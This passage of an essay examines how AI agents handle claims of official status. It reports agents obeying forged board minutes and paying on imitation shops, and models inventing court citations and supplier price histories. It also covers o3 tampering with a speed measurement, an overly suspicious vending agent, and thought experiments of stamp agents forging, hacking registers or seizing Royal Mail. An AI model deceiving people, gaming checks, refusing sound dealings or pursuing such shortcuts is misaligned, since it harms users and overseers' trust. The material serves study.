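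Li and colleagues found less of this. When they gave the scripted agents an irrelevant habit, GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of eight norms it had already mastered. But in the main experiment, 43 percent of the rules that Claude Opus 5 wrote down had no basis in the real norm. A document checker with that tendency might refuse a valid licence that arrived in a white envelope because every earlier one had come in a blue envelope.

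NormGym has no equivalent of the altar or the chieftains, and its norms stay fixed while the newcomer learns. It therefore tests whether a model can infer a rule from sanctions, but not whether the model can find an authority and keep up with its changes.

### Inferring rules without punishment

Correct behaviour by others contains a lot of information, and a different kind of learner can use it. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, gave an agent a list of 68 possible norms for a world with apple trees and a river. The agent assumes that everyone else follows some shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. It then updates the probability of each possible norm v after every action it sees:

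> P(v | action) ∝ P(action | v) × P(v)

Suppose an agent starts with a 5 percent probability that taking apples from another agent's land is forbidden. If agents would pass by such apples 90 percent of the time under that norm, and 30 percent of the time without it, each agent seen passing by triples the odds that the norm exists. After six such observations, the probability is about 97 percent, even if nobody has been punished. Seeing one theft would then reduce it to about 85 percent, since thefts are seven times as likely without the norm.

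In the experiments, the agent watched three experienced agents who followed five norms. Within 300 steps it had learned 83 percent of them on average, while earlier methods based on trial, error and sanctions needed millions of steps. But only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, so it found roughly four of the five and added nine that didn't exist. Some of these overlapped with real norms. In other cases, the agent took something that never happened to be forbidden. For example, it concluded that moving was forbidden when the river was very dirty, because somebody always cleaned the river before it got that bad. It also tended to miss a real duty to pay the river cleaners in apples, because the farmers had trouble catching up with them to deliver the payment.

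As with hand-written rules, a person can read what the agent has learned and delete the nine mistakes. However, comparing the agent with language models isn't quite fair, because Oldenburg and Tan's agent only had to choose from a list somebody had written, while NormGym's newcomers had to think of the norm themselves.

Learners can also create norms where none existed. When Oldenburg and Tan put three learning agents together without any experienced ones, the agents watched one another, tried out possible norms and gradually agreed on some, many of them useless. General agreement is therefore weaker evidence of an authority if the observers are also the ones who agree.

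### Deferring to those who know

A newcomer that can't recognise valid money may still be able to talk and ask about it. In *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that speakers divide the work of knowing what their words apply to, which he called the division of linguistic labour. Most people who buy gold rings can't test for gold, but their word "gold" refers to gold because they are willing to rely on people who can. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

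Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply theories of this kind to computers in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They imagine a program called SmartCredit that scores loan applicants, and ask why its output is about credit risk instead of meaning nothing. They argue that the answer may lie outside the program, in its history and its connections with people and things. Philosophers developed these theories for human speakers, so Cappelen and Dever want to remove the parts that apply only to human minds. If they are right, inspecting a network's weights may not be enough to find out what its output means.

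Their approach could help with the problem that training examples fit more than one concept. If a central bank labelled a detector's training notes and its staff correct the detector's mistakes, one could reasonably say that the detector's label "genuine" means "issued by the central bank". The detector is then wrong to accept the lucky forgery, though it would be right if "genuine" meant only "similar to the training notes".

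But settling what an answer means doesn't make it correct. A machine whose output was about legal tender would still have accepted old 500-rupee notes after they lost that status at midnight, and its answers would have been false. Putnam's ring buyer also changes his mind when a jeweller tells him that the ring is brass, and most detectors don't revise their answers this way. A detector that never consults anyone defers, at best, through the people who maintain it. An AI agent that checks a register and accepts the answer comes closer to what Putnam described.

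Judging money also takes a different kind of expert from judging gold. A chemist examines a ring to find out whether it is gold, but her examination doesn't make it gold. A central bank makes a note money by issuing it. Its records of what it issued can therefore be better evidence than its experts' opinion of the paper, as the Bank of Portugal's mistake about Reis's note showed.

### Obeyed, or entitled to obedience

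A newcomer that looks for the institution people obey may find a powerful one with no right to rule. If everyone in Skymeadow followed a chieftain who had locked up her predecessor, the normative module would correctly predict what people would criticize and follow her too. She would be authoritative by Hadfield's definition. In the town where Smith's murderer doctored the house register, a newcomer would learn to treat the murderer as the owner.

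Hadfield and Weingast's model offers some protection, since people have little reason to voluntarily enforce the judgments of a secretive or biased institution. But the model by design excludes any body that can impose its judgments by force, and such a body depends less on voluntary enforcement.

The rule at the top of Hart's chain of authority exists because courts and officials accept it, so their behaviour is the right evidence for it. Behaviour is much weaker evidence further down the chain, where a higher rule determines who has authority. Waterlow and Sons accepted Reis as the Bank of Portugal's agent, although he wasn't. A careful system could learn from people's behaviour that they look to parliament and the courts, then use those institutions' rules and records to check anyone who claims to act under their authority.

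The learners could also affect the institutions they follow. After Hadfield's talk, a listener worried that institutions would drift away from people as AI agents took over more of their work. She replied that following human institutions doesn't require AI agents to take part in them, for instance by serving on juries. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that humans must keep authority over the purposes of such agents, and that this authority must itself be accountable to the people it affects. A newcomer can look for signs of accountability as well as obedience, such as whether members can appeal a ruling.

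### From permitted actions to valid objects

All of these experiments concern what agents may do. None includes a forged note or a revoked licence, so applying their results to the validity of objects is an inference that still needs testing. Definitions in this field also concern behaviour rather than objects such as banknotes. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), for example, defines normative behaviour through conventional patterns of sanctioning.

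One way to apply the proposal to objects is to treat accepting an object as the action. In India, a shop assistant's system that had learned to treat the government as the authority on money could have refused the old notes from midnight, once it had processed Modi's announcement. It would have needed no new photographs and no experience of getting into trouble. If the proposal works for objects at all, it should work best in cases like this.

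It would do worse if it had to learn from sanctions alone, because people can punish only what they notice. Nobody would criticise a shop for taking the lucky forgery, but its bank would object to the washed note. The system would learn to predict which notes people accept, and would get both notes wrong by the central bank's rules. Corrections would also be rare. At the euro's rate of 14 counterfeits per million notes, a shop whose bank caught half of them would receive about one correction for every 143,000 notes.

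Sanctions can also mislead, because they show that someone lacked permission to do something, not that they lacked the power to do it. If a priest married a couple against his church's orders, a newcomer who saw only the bishop's anger might wrongly conclude that the wedding didn't count. To learn that it did, the newcomer would have to watch what people did afterwards, such as whether the church entered the marriage in its register and whether the priest refused to marry either spouse to someone else.

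## When AI agents accept or invent official status

Language-model agents now buy stock, pay deposits and help write court filings, so they regularly handle documents presented as official. Some agents have accepted an official status that nobody had conferred. Models have also invented court rulings, and have relied on rulings and papers that had lost their standing even though their wording had not changed.

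### A boardroom coup over a vending machine

In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* let an AI agent called Claudius run a vending machine in its newsroom. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* dates the installation to mid-November. The AI company Anthropic supplied the model, a version of Claude, and the startup Andon Labs built the rest of the system. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and chatted with nearly 70 journalists. Its instructions were to make a profit, but the journalists tried to get things for free.

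The Wall Street Journal's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025) describes an AI agent, Claudius, that ran a vending machine in the newspaper's office. One editor invented a company rule about disclosing someone's identity, told Claudius it had broken the rule, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero. Anthropic then supplied a version with a newer model and a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and supervised Claudius. For a while, the two agents refused requests for lower prices.

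The reporter Katherine Long then posted a PDF that supposedly proved the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included "fun, joy and excitement". She also posted invented minutes in which the company's board suspended Cash's approval powers and halted all sales for profit. Claudius warned Cash that the minutes "appear to be fabricated" and looked like attempted fraud. Cash replied that Long had to get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting. But after discussing it further with Claudius, Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

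Cash's check had the same flaw as the one Waterlow and Sons made before printing the Portuguese notes. Waterlow asked the Bank of Portugal's governor for authorisation but sent the request through one of the swindlers. Similarly, Cash told Claudius to get the confirmation through Long. Long's minutes also named people in the chat as board members, so a confirmation might have come from someone whose directorship she had invented.

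Both agents had recognised the forgery, so a better forgery detector wouldn't have helped much. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the agents' context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, had filled up with messages, which made it harder for the agents to keep track of their goals. The model also had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic's customers use. The experiment doesn't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, since dozens of journalists spent three weeks looking for weaknesses.

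Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an earlier, similar case in the company's own offices, during a staff vote on the chief executive agent's name. Without a document or any other evidence, one employee convinced Claudius that their whole part of the organisation had voted for a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The organisers had to step in and give the job back to Cash.

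### Imitation shops

Agents that shop on the web also have to judge who is behind a website. In 2025 Guardio, which sells protection against scams, tested Comet, a browser with a built-in AI agent. Its report, *Scamlexity*, describes how researchers used an AI tool to make an imitation Walmart site from a single prompt, then told Comet to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs Comet filled in the saved address and card details and paid without asking for confirmation. In others it refused, or asked the user to complete the purchase. Guardio has a commercial interest in alarming results, and it doesn't give the number of runs that ended each way, so the test shows only that Comet could fail in this way.

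In *ScamWorld*, a larger, independent study, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites from pages that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. They gave agents running on six models ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. Every scam site displayed a warning sign before the agent could pay or hand over information. In about half of the scam sites, the original pages already contained at least part of this sign, and the researchers added it to the rest.

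Depending on the model, agents completed the payment or other final step in 11 to 35 percent of the scam tasks, and in 10 to 23 percent of those on sites that impersonated a brand or an authority. They also completed 94 to 100 percent of the tasks on legitimate sites, so they weren't avoiding scams by refusing everything. Stronger models than those tested were already available and may do better.

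When Wu and colleagues asked the same models directly whether a site was legitimate or a scam, the models identified 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of the sites that had previously deceived them. As with Cash and the board minutes, agents sometimes recognised a problem and acted anyway. In 45 percent of the cases where they went ahead with the original request, they had first mentioned a specific risk. One agent on a Russian site paid 200 roubles after noting that the payment was required to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus.

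The researchers then changed one feature of the tests at a time, using three of the models for most of the comparisons:

| Change | Effect on the share of agents deceived |
|---|---|
| Adding a one-sentence warning about scams | −24 points |
| Telling the agent that payments are real | −1 point |
| Allowing it to visit other websites | +1 point |
| Hiding the web address | +2 points |
| Removing fake reviews, seals and team pages | +5 points |

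Three models were warned that some websites might be scams and that they should check before paying or sharing details. Without the warning, they had been deceived about 25 percent of the time, and with it the problem nearly disappeared. The agents were evidently capable of much more caution than they normally used.

The warning also lowered the completion rate for legitimate tasks by 3 percentage points. If 1 in 100 shops an agent visits were fraudulent, the warning would prevent about 24 frauds in 10,000 purchases and block nearly 300 honest purchases. That could still be worthwhile, because a blocked purchase usually does much less harm than a stolen card. But the drop represents only about five failed tasks, so its true size is uncertain.

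### Too much suspicion

Later agents have resisted at least some tricks of this sort. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Andon Labs let about 25 *Fortune* journalists test a purchasing agent called Vendo before a conference. One journalist used Claude to write a fake letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior *Fortune* staff and instructing Vendo to treat a request as officially approved. Vendo refused, but it had also refused requests for guns, marijuana and edible insects, so it might have refused this one even if the letter had been real. To find out whether Vendo refused because the letter was fake, someone would have had to send a genuine letter with the same request.

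An agent can also be too suspicious. Andon Labs runs a simulation in which a model manages a vending machine for a year, starting with 500 dollars. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, summarises the results for Claude Fable 5.2. The model recognised the test and recalled details from a paper about it. It doubted that the parties it dealt with were real and suspected a set-up when a supplier went bankrupt. It placed only small orders, missed wholesale discounts and paid 40 percent more than others for the same goods. It finished twelfth with about 9,600 dollars, compared with about 16,500 for the leading model. Andon Labs attributed only part of the poor result to caution.

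The model's suspicions had some basis, since the simulation includes dishonest suppliers and bankruptcies. But general distrust reduces false acceptances by increasing false rejections, like raising the threshold on a banknote detector. To reduce both, an agent needs evidence that separates honest suppliers from dishonest ones.

### Court cases that no court decided

A language model can also produce something that looks official but has no issuer. An American court citation usually gives the parties' names, a volume, a page, a court and a year. A model trained on thousands of these citations can easily write another in the same form, even if no court decided the case.

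The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a passenger sued an airline over a knee injury. His lawyers filed a brief citing six decisions that ChatGPT had invented, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it responded that it was and that he could find it in the main legal databases. The judge asked the court that had supposedly decided the case to search its records, and the court's clerk found no such case. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm 5,000 dollars.

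The lawyer's second question was a poor check because ChatGPT supplied both the citation and the confirmation. The clerk's search was independent of ChatGPT, and it was easy because a real citation gives the volume and page where the case appears. Checking a banknote is harder because a shopkeeper usually can't look up when the central bank issued it.

Fines have not stopped invented citations. By November 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases worldwide in which courts had found or suggested that someone relied on material an AI had made up. The cases involved both professionals and people without lawyers. The list can't give an error rate because it omits fabrications that nobody noticed and filings in which AI caused no trouble.

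*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), by Varun Magesh and colleagues, tested commercial legal research tools that search collections of real legal documents before answering. The tools still gave false or wrongly sourced answers between 17 and 33 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for GPT-4, which answered without those collections. These errors included citing real decisions for something the court never held, as well as inventing cases. The figures are for 2024 products and don't show how current ones perform.

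Models may also make things up to gain an advantage. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories while negotiating with simulated suppliers. Nothing in *Mata* suggests that ChatGPT had such a purpose when it invented correctly formatted citations for a lawyer who wanted them.

### When the ruling changes but the words don't

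A court overrules a precedent when it declares that courts should no longer follow an earlier decision. The text of the earlier opinion doesn't change, just as India's 500-rupee notes stayed the same when they lost their status. A lawyer who reads only the old opinion can't tell that it has been overruled.

*Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested five models on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases. Each model received the full text of the later opinion, typically about 17,600 words, and was asked which case or cases the opinion had overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 73 percent of the pairs and GPT-5 for 71 percent. Two of the other models were right for about 2 percent or less. GPT-5 was right for 82 percent of rulings since 1954 but only 6 of the 17 from before 1882.

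The models also made different mistakes when the question changed. When Zhang and colleagues named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier one, GPT-5 correctly said yes 75 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so only 42 percent of the time and usually answered "unknown" otherwise, even though it had named the overruled case for 73 percent of the pairs. When asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models correctly said no every time, but that question is much easier because the dates alone are enough to answer it.

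One wrong answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was that a 1914 decision had overruled *Miles v. Graham*. The researchers classed this as a hallucination because the opinion they supplied never mentions that case. A search for invented citations would have missed the error because *Miles v. Graham* is a real case, but the Supreme Court decided it in 1925, so comparing the dates would have revealed the mistake.

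These scores probably overstate how well the same models would notice an overruling in practice, because the researchers gave them the right document. In ordinary research, a lawyer or an agent often starts with the old case and has to discover that a later one exists. Models released since these tests may read long opinions better.

*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) comes closer to the everyday task. It has systems classify 6,294 plainly worded claims about American law as supported, refuted or overruled. GPT-4o did worse when it could search the web freely than when it relied on memory, partly because its searches returned cases that had little to do with the claim or carried no authority on it.

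To create the collection's "overruled" labels, Putta and colleagues had a language model find contradictions between cases, then checked whether the later case had a result such as "reversed". But when the Supreme Court reverses a judgment, it normally changes a lower court's result rather than overruling one of its own precedents. Human reviewers accepted only 74 percent of the "overruled" claims they examined, compared with about 90 percent of the others. The researchers drew the 500 test claims from those the reviewers had accepted, but most of the training labels had no human review.

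Scientific papers can lose their standing in a similar way. When a journal retracts a paper, it usually publishes a separate notice, and copies of the original often remain online without it. In 2025, Mike Thelwall and colleagues reported asking GPT-4o mini to assess 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns. None of its 6,510 reports, 30 for each paper, mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. When asked whether claims from the retracted papers were true, it answered positively about two-thirds of the time. GPT-4o mini is a small model, and a newer one with a search tool could look for retractions. But it would have to do so without being asked, since a paper's argument can be just as persuasive after a retraction as before.

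### Is authority only a style?

One explanation for these failures is that language models don't properly represent institutional roles. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, point out that a model learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text, so it processes a judge's ruling and a forum post about sentencing in the same way. But the ruling is binding because of who gave it and in what position, which the words alone don't establish. The model can therefore learn how officials write without reliably keeping track of who has authority.

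Ceresa and Ceresa argue that models don't reliably keep track of a role across a conversation. This could explain why Cash first defended its position as chief executive and later gave it up. If Cash had treated its position as a fact about the business, further discussion with Claudius shouldn't have been enough to make it give the position up.

Their experiment is much narrower. They gave three models 100 everyday situations, such as a child falling over in a park. Each situation came with two instructions, for example to respond as a "communal" person and as an "independent" person. They compared each model's internal activity under the two instructions to find a direction from independent to communal. They then used 35 new situations without these instructions to measure where each model fell by default, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (communal).

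Llama 2, an older model, had a communal score of −0.047, slightly past the independent end of the scale. On a similar scale for honesty, it scored 0.707. The newer Llama 3 scored higher for honesty, at 0.905, but its communal score was about the same, at −0.039. Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that developers trained models for honesty but not for the roles that democratic institutions need.

But being communal is different from recognising authority. A very independent person can still know that a judge, unlike a passer-by, may issue a court order. The experiment also left out all institutional vocabulary, so it couldn't show whether the models distinguish a judge from a passer-by. The results were also mixed, as two of the three models leaned strongly towards accountable on a scale from independent to accountable. All three models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the paper acknowledges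 that it measured internal representations, not behaviour.

The behaviour of agents gives only limited support to the explanation that official style persuades them. In the ScamWorld tests, removing fake seals and reviews from scam websites made agents slightly easier to deceive, although the difference could be chance. The style explanation predicts that it would make them harder to deceive. Claudius also called the board minutes fabricated despite their official look, and it accepted Mihir's election without any document.

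### Unable to check, or too eager to help?

A rival explanation is that the agents had no way to check official claims and that their training made them too obliging. These are separate problems with different remedies.

There is fairly good evidence that agents put the task ahead of their doubts. Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from training models to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. Cash was supposed to be stricter, but it approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it denied them. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, so it shared many of the same weaknesses. In the ScamWorld tests, of the 354 deceived agents that expressed concern, 317 gave the user's request as a reason to go ahead. Some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. An agent's stated reason may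 not be the real cause of its behaviour, but the large effect of a one-sentence warning also suggests that the agents were putting the task first.

A lack of access mattered less on those websites, because the warning signs were on the pages. It would matter much more for a fake as good as Reis's banknotes. The vending machine case fell in between. Claudius could search the web, and Delaware's public company search might have shown whether the corporation existed. But companies don't file board minutes there, so Claudius would have had to ask whoever really ran the business about the minutes. A signed digital credential could have settled whether an order came from someone entitled to give it.

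Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same agent a mixture of genuine and forged board resolutions, sometimes with access to an official register of resolutions and sometimes without. The test would need genuine resolutions because otherwise an agent that refused everything would get a perfect score. If the agent rejected the forgeries only when it had the register, lack of access would probably be the main problem. If it had the register but never opened it, it would need a better habit of checking. If it found no matching entry but still obeyed the forged resolution, it would be either too obliging or unaware of what gives a resolution its authority.

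The benefit of a register is easy to estimate. Let a be the share of forgeries the agent accepts without a register, c the chance that it checks the register when it has one, and h the chance that it follows what it finds. If the register is correct, and the agent is equally likely to check every document, then

> share of forgeries accepted with a register = a × (1 − c × h)

Suppose an agent accepts 30 percent of forgeries without checking a register, and follows the register 95 percent of the time when it does check. It will accept about 27 percent of forgeries if it checks one document in ten, and 1.5 percent if it checks every document.

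The closest existing tests gave models access to sources other than an issuer's register, so they did not measure whether an agent would obey a register's entries. When Wu and colleagues told two models that they could consult other websites, neither did so in 100 episodes. If the models had checked even 3 percent of the time, there would have been about a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one check. GPT-4o did use its web search in *CaseFacts*, but its answers got worse. The legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested searched curated collections, and they made fewer errors than GPT-4 did from memory. That result is encouraging, but the tools differed from GPT-4 in other ways, and the test used legal questions rather than forged documents.

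Developers can require checks rather than let the agent decide whether to make them. Anthropic reports that one of its most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching prices and delivery times before answering a request for a new product. Software could similarly block a price change ordered by a board resolution until it finds a matching entry in a register that the journalists can't edit.

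## What happens when a system pursues a goal stated in institutional terms

A register that the journalists can't edit would protect Claudius from them. It would give much less protection if Claudius could edit it, because an agent with a profit target might have a reason to enter its own board resolution. An agent can create false status as well as be deceived by it, and it has more reason to create it when its task is to obtain something valid.

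Suppose a company tells an agent to "obtain 1,000 valid stamps". Buying them first-class from Royal Mail would cost £1,250 at the October 2023 price of £1.25 each. The instruction doesn't mention buying them, and the agent could appear to succeed for less.

### Four shortcuts

Under the working formula, a stamp's status depends on its history and on Royal Mail's rules. The people who reward the agent learn about that status indirectly. Leaving out many smaller links, the causes run like this:

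> history + rules → status
>
> history → appearance and register → people's beliefs → reward

An honest agent changes the history by buying stamps. An agent with a printer, a network connection and an email account can also act at other points.

The agent could print copies of a stamp. A thousand might cost £20 in paper and ink, and a camera that counted stamps would count them all. If they all had the same barcode, Royal Mail's scanners would presumably detect the second one posted, so an agent that expected a scan might also break into the register and add a thousand new barcodes. Copies printed with those barcodes would pass the scan, but they would still be void because nobody with authority had issued them.

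The agent could also deceive people. It might send the company a forged receipt, or convince every postal worker in Britain that its copies were genuine. The copies would then carry letters for years, like the lucky forgery, without becoming valid.

The agent could get valid stamps by changing the rules. Suppose Royal Mail had stopped swapping old stamps for barcoded ones, so dealers sold the old ones as curiosities for 5p each. The agent could buy a thousand for £50 and get Royal Mail to make them valid again. Unlike printing, hacking or lying, this shortcut would produce valid stamps, so they would pass even a perfect test of validity.

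Reis tried versions of most of these in 1925, and he attempted the last by buying shares in the Bank of Portugal.

The choice among the four candidate targets for a specification partly determines which shortcut an agent has reason to take. An agent that aims at acceptance doesn't need real stamps if it can persuade people, and one that aims at the register doesn't need them if it can edit the database. Aiming at the rules removes both incentives but leaves a reason to change the rules. Beliefs and rules are also hard to separate at the top of Hart's chain of authority, where a rule exists because officials accept it. An agent that persuaded enough officials to accept a new supreme authority would therefore have changed the law rather than merely deceived them about it.

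### An apricot on a plate

Researchers discussed the first three shortcuts long before agents could buy anything. Yudkowsky wrote most of the AI pages on Arbital, a reference site. Its page *Environmental goals* describes an agent that should put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives a video feed, and a person presses a reward button when they see an apricot there. This works as long as a real apricot is the only way to get the button pressed. A more capable agent might make a cheap fake apricot, press the button itself, rewire the button or take over its signal.

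Arbital offers a small mathematical model of the example as an untested proposal. The variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment, and E₁ is the goal, such as an apricot on the plate. The agent observes a complicated signal S, takes an action A and receives a reward R. During training, the designers restrict A to a narrow range that keeps some of the environmental variables at zero, and R equals E₁ as long as those variables are zero. When the designers later widen the range, the agent can change those variables too, and some of these changes produce reward more easily than E₁ does.

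For stamps, let E₁ be the number of valid stamps and E₂ the number of printed copies, and suppose a camera counts both:

> R = E₁ + E₂

If the agent can only buy stamps during training, E₂ is always zero and the reward matches the goal. With a printer and £100, the agent can either buy 80 stamps at £1.25 each or print 5,000 copies at 2p each. Printing earns over 60 times the reward but produces no valid stamps.

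A better camera doesn't solve the problem, because the agent may be able to interfere with that one too. According to Arbital, a realistic version of the model should let the agent interfere with every sensor, for instance by putting a screen in front of the camera. Otherwise an agent could seem to have learned the goal when it had only learned to produce a particular camera reading. Real AI models have since done something similar. In 2025 METR, which tests such models, found that when OpenAI's o3 was asked to make a program faster, it sometimes interfered with the measurement of the program's speed.

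Arbital considers two remedies. Designers could use the statistics of causal models to identify the goal as a hidden cause of what the agent observes, then build an agent that keeps pursuing that cause as its powers grow. Or they could train the agent not to tamper. They would repeatedly give it new powers that made cheating easier, and use a second signal to tell it when it had cheated. They would then switch off that signal, add more powers and see whether the agent still avoided cheating. The agent would also have to use the new powers to get more apricots, since one that had stopped learning would pass the test too easily.

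Yudkowsky thought the second remedy was easier to try but shallower. An agent that had learned only to avoid tampering with the button might still let somebody else tamper with it. A stamp agent trained this way might never print a counterfeit but still buy a thousand from a dishonest dealer.

### Two stamp collectors

*The Stamp Collector* (2015), a story by AI researcher Nate Soares, argues that a machine can pursue things in the world even though it receives only readings. In the story, a robot trades trinkets for stamps. Some philosophers discover that it chooses by using a model of the world inside its head, and they conclude that it must be trying to increase the stamp count in its memory rather than to get stamps. But when the robot considers tampering with that count, its model predicts that it will have no more stamps than before, so it chooses the stamps.

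The robot can still make mistakes about the world, such as accepting a good fake. But it doesn't seek out these mistakes, because it compares plans by the number of stamps it predicts, not by the readings it predicts. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls this design an observation-utility agent. Such an agent judges a plan by its present standard instead of predicting what its evaluator will report after the plan has changed the evaluator.

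A goal about the world can be dangerous as well. In a 2015 Computerphile video on YouTube, the AI safety educator Rob Miles imagined an internet-connected machine that predicts how many stamps its owner would have after every sequence of messages it could send, then sends the sequence that would yield the most. It starts by buying stamps online, soon turns to fraud, hijacks the world's printers, and eventually treats human bodies as a source of carbon, hydrogen and oxygen for paper.

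Miles's machine counts anything that is physically a stamp. If it counted only valid stamps, the hijacked printers would be useless, because nobody authorised them to issue postage. The machine would instead have a reason to take control of Royal Mail.

### The most accurate explanation of a label

Building Soares's robot requires some way to tell it what a stamp is. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* explains why labelled examples may not be enough. One person puts objects in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry on a pedestal. The button press has a long causal history:

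> farm → strawberry → pedestal → person sees it → person decides → button

The designers want the AI to learn the concept "strawberry", but "whatever gets the button pressed" predicts the labels at least as well. If the person pressing the button slips and accidentally labels a scarf as a strawberry, only the button concept fits that label. If 10 labels in 1,000 are mistakes like this, the intended concept fits 990 labels and the button concept fits all 1,000.

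Many of the labels used to train a stamp checker might come from Royal Mail's expert examiners, who rejected a genuine stamp of Catherine Prest's. The concept "stamps that the examiners approve" would correctly predict that ruling, while "valid stamps" would not. A recogniser that learned the first concept would repeat the examiners' mistakes. An agent that learned to pursue the examiners' approval could do more harm, because it would benefit from finding fakes that they approve.

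One of several remedies Arbital discusses is a conservative agent, which would stay close to the methods in its positive examples. If people had always bought strawberries at a supermarket, it would buy them there too. This works fairly well for stamps, because somebody who buys from a post office in the usual way will nearly always get valid ones, and the agent doesn't need to know what makes them valid. But it would miss legitimate bargains, such as swapping a drawer of old stamps for barcoded ones.

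Another remedy is for the agent to ask its trainers what they meant. It mustn't find out by experiment, because if it makes a plastic strawberry and the person presses the button, the result supports the wrong concept. Designers could also forbid explanations that pass through the person's mind or hand. According to Arbital, the AI might then build a model of the person into an extremely complicated definition of "strawberry", though limiting complexity might prevent this.

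*Stable Pointers to Value II* describes a similar difficulty for a system that learns to build bridges. A classifier that works on camera images could mistake a video of a bridge for a bridge. Demski therefore considers a system that first learns a model of the physical world, then learns which states of that model contain a bridge. This system should reject the video for the right reason, because nobody in the model has built anything.

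A system might learn that "building a bridge" means "the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building for this system". That hypothesis fits every label by definition. More negative examples can't rule it out, because an example that did so would have to be labelled both positive and negative. Demski suggests asking people about imaginary cases instead, including worlds in which nobody is labelling bridges.

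The lucky forgery, a fake that no examiner will ever catch, and the washed note, a genuine note that every examiner will reject, are imaginary cases of this kind. Asking people to judge them separates validity from the examiners' opinions. Designers can imagine a bridge in a world without people, but they can't do the same with a stamp, which needs somebody to issue it and an institution that gives that act its effect.

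Language models make part of this easier because they are trained on a lot of text about stamps. A designer can use the phrase "valid stamp" instead of building the concept from button presses. But developers also train models by rewarding results that pass a check, which can favour results that pass even when the stamp isn't valid.

### Wanting something you can't see

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* argues that these failures all arise because people's values depend mostly on latent variables, which are things people infer instead of observing. For example, someone may care whether a missing friend is happy but never find out. Their choices can depend only on their estimate of the friend's happiness, but they value the friend's actual happiness.

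Wentworth imagines an AI that shows people pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank them. If they rank a world lower only when the pictures include news of mass graves, the AI may learn that they prefer unreported massacres. Similarly, a collector might rank stamp albums from photographs. If she scores good forgeries the same as genuine stamps, and marks an album down only when the photographs show a policeman, a stamp agent may conclude that she doesn't mind undetected forgeries.

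Some latent variables don't correspond to anything. An AI can't make ghosts happy if there are no ghosts, even for someone who wants them to be happy. "Tree", by contrast, refers to a pattern that an AI with a very different model of the world could also find, because examining one tree helps predict what others are like.

Official validity seems to be real, since it helps predict whether Royal Mail will deliver a letter, whether a bank will credit a note and which side will win in court. But some institutional goals refer to things that don't exist. For example, a student may want a degree with the official recognition promised by one of Axact's invented accreditors. No agent can obtain that, because the accreditor had no such recognition to give. The agent should tell the student this instead of producing the certificate.

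Even if an agent solves the pointers problem for stamps and finds the right pattern, it may still be able to change that pattern, because the pattern consists partly of what people do.

### A million counterfeit dollars

Even an agent with a flawed idea of money might not exploit the flaw. Two commenters on an AI forum debated the case of an agent that has learned to earn money by honest work. But its value function, the part that scores predicted outcomes, rates a million counterfeit dollars at least as highly as a million real ones. Both expect the agent not to deceive itself about how much money it has, for much the same reason that Soares's robot leaves its counter alone. They disagree about whether it would become a forger.

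The pessimist thinks a capable planner would find the flaws in its own scoring, because planning means searching for outcomes with high scores. An agent that can think of opening a printing shop to make money can also think of printing the money itself. Training will have corrected the flaws the agent ran into, but a new environment brings new ones. If its scoring counted counterfeits as dollars, the agent would have no reason to think anything had gone wrong, even though the people who wanted real dollars would be unhappy.

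The optimist replies that a flaw in the scoring doesn't give the agent a goal of exploiting it. During training, rewards strengthened the habits and plans that led to paid work, but never the different steps that forgery takes. The agent judges plans with its value function, but it is looking for money, not high scores, so it has no particular reason to search for scoring mistakes.

The pessimist's best answer is that a flaw in the value function can shape the planner during training, even if the agent never examines its own scoring. Suppose the value function slightly overrates blue diamonds. Actions that lead to them then get stronger reinforcement, so training makes the agent favour blueness. If it later finds a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting diamonds.

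They also disagreed about how much searching is safe. The optimist compared planning to choosing the best of 10,000 pictures from a program that generates faces. The winners will probably still be faces, because the program almost never produces the strange patterns that fool a face detector. The pessimist accepted this but pointed out that an agent may search many times. If a share p of the plans it generates are forgery plans, and it considers N plans, then

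> chance of considering at least one forgery plan = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

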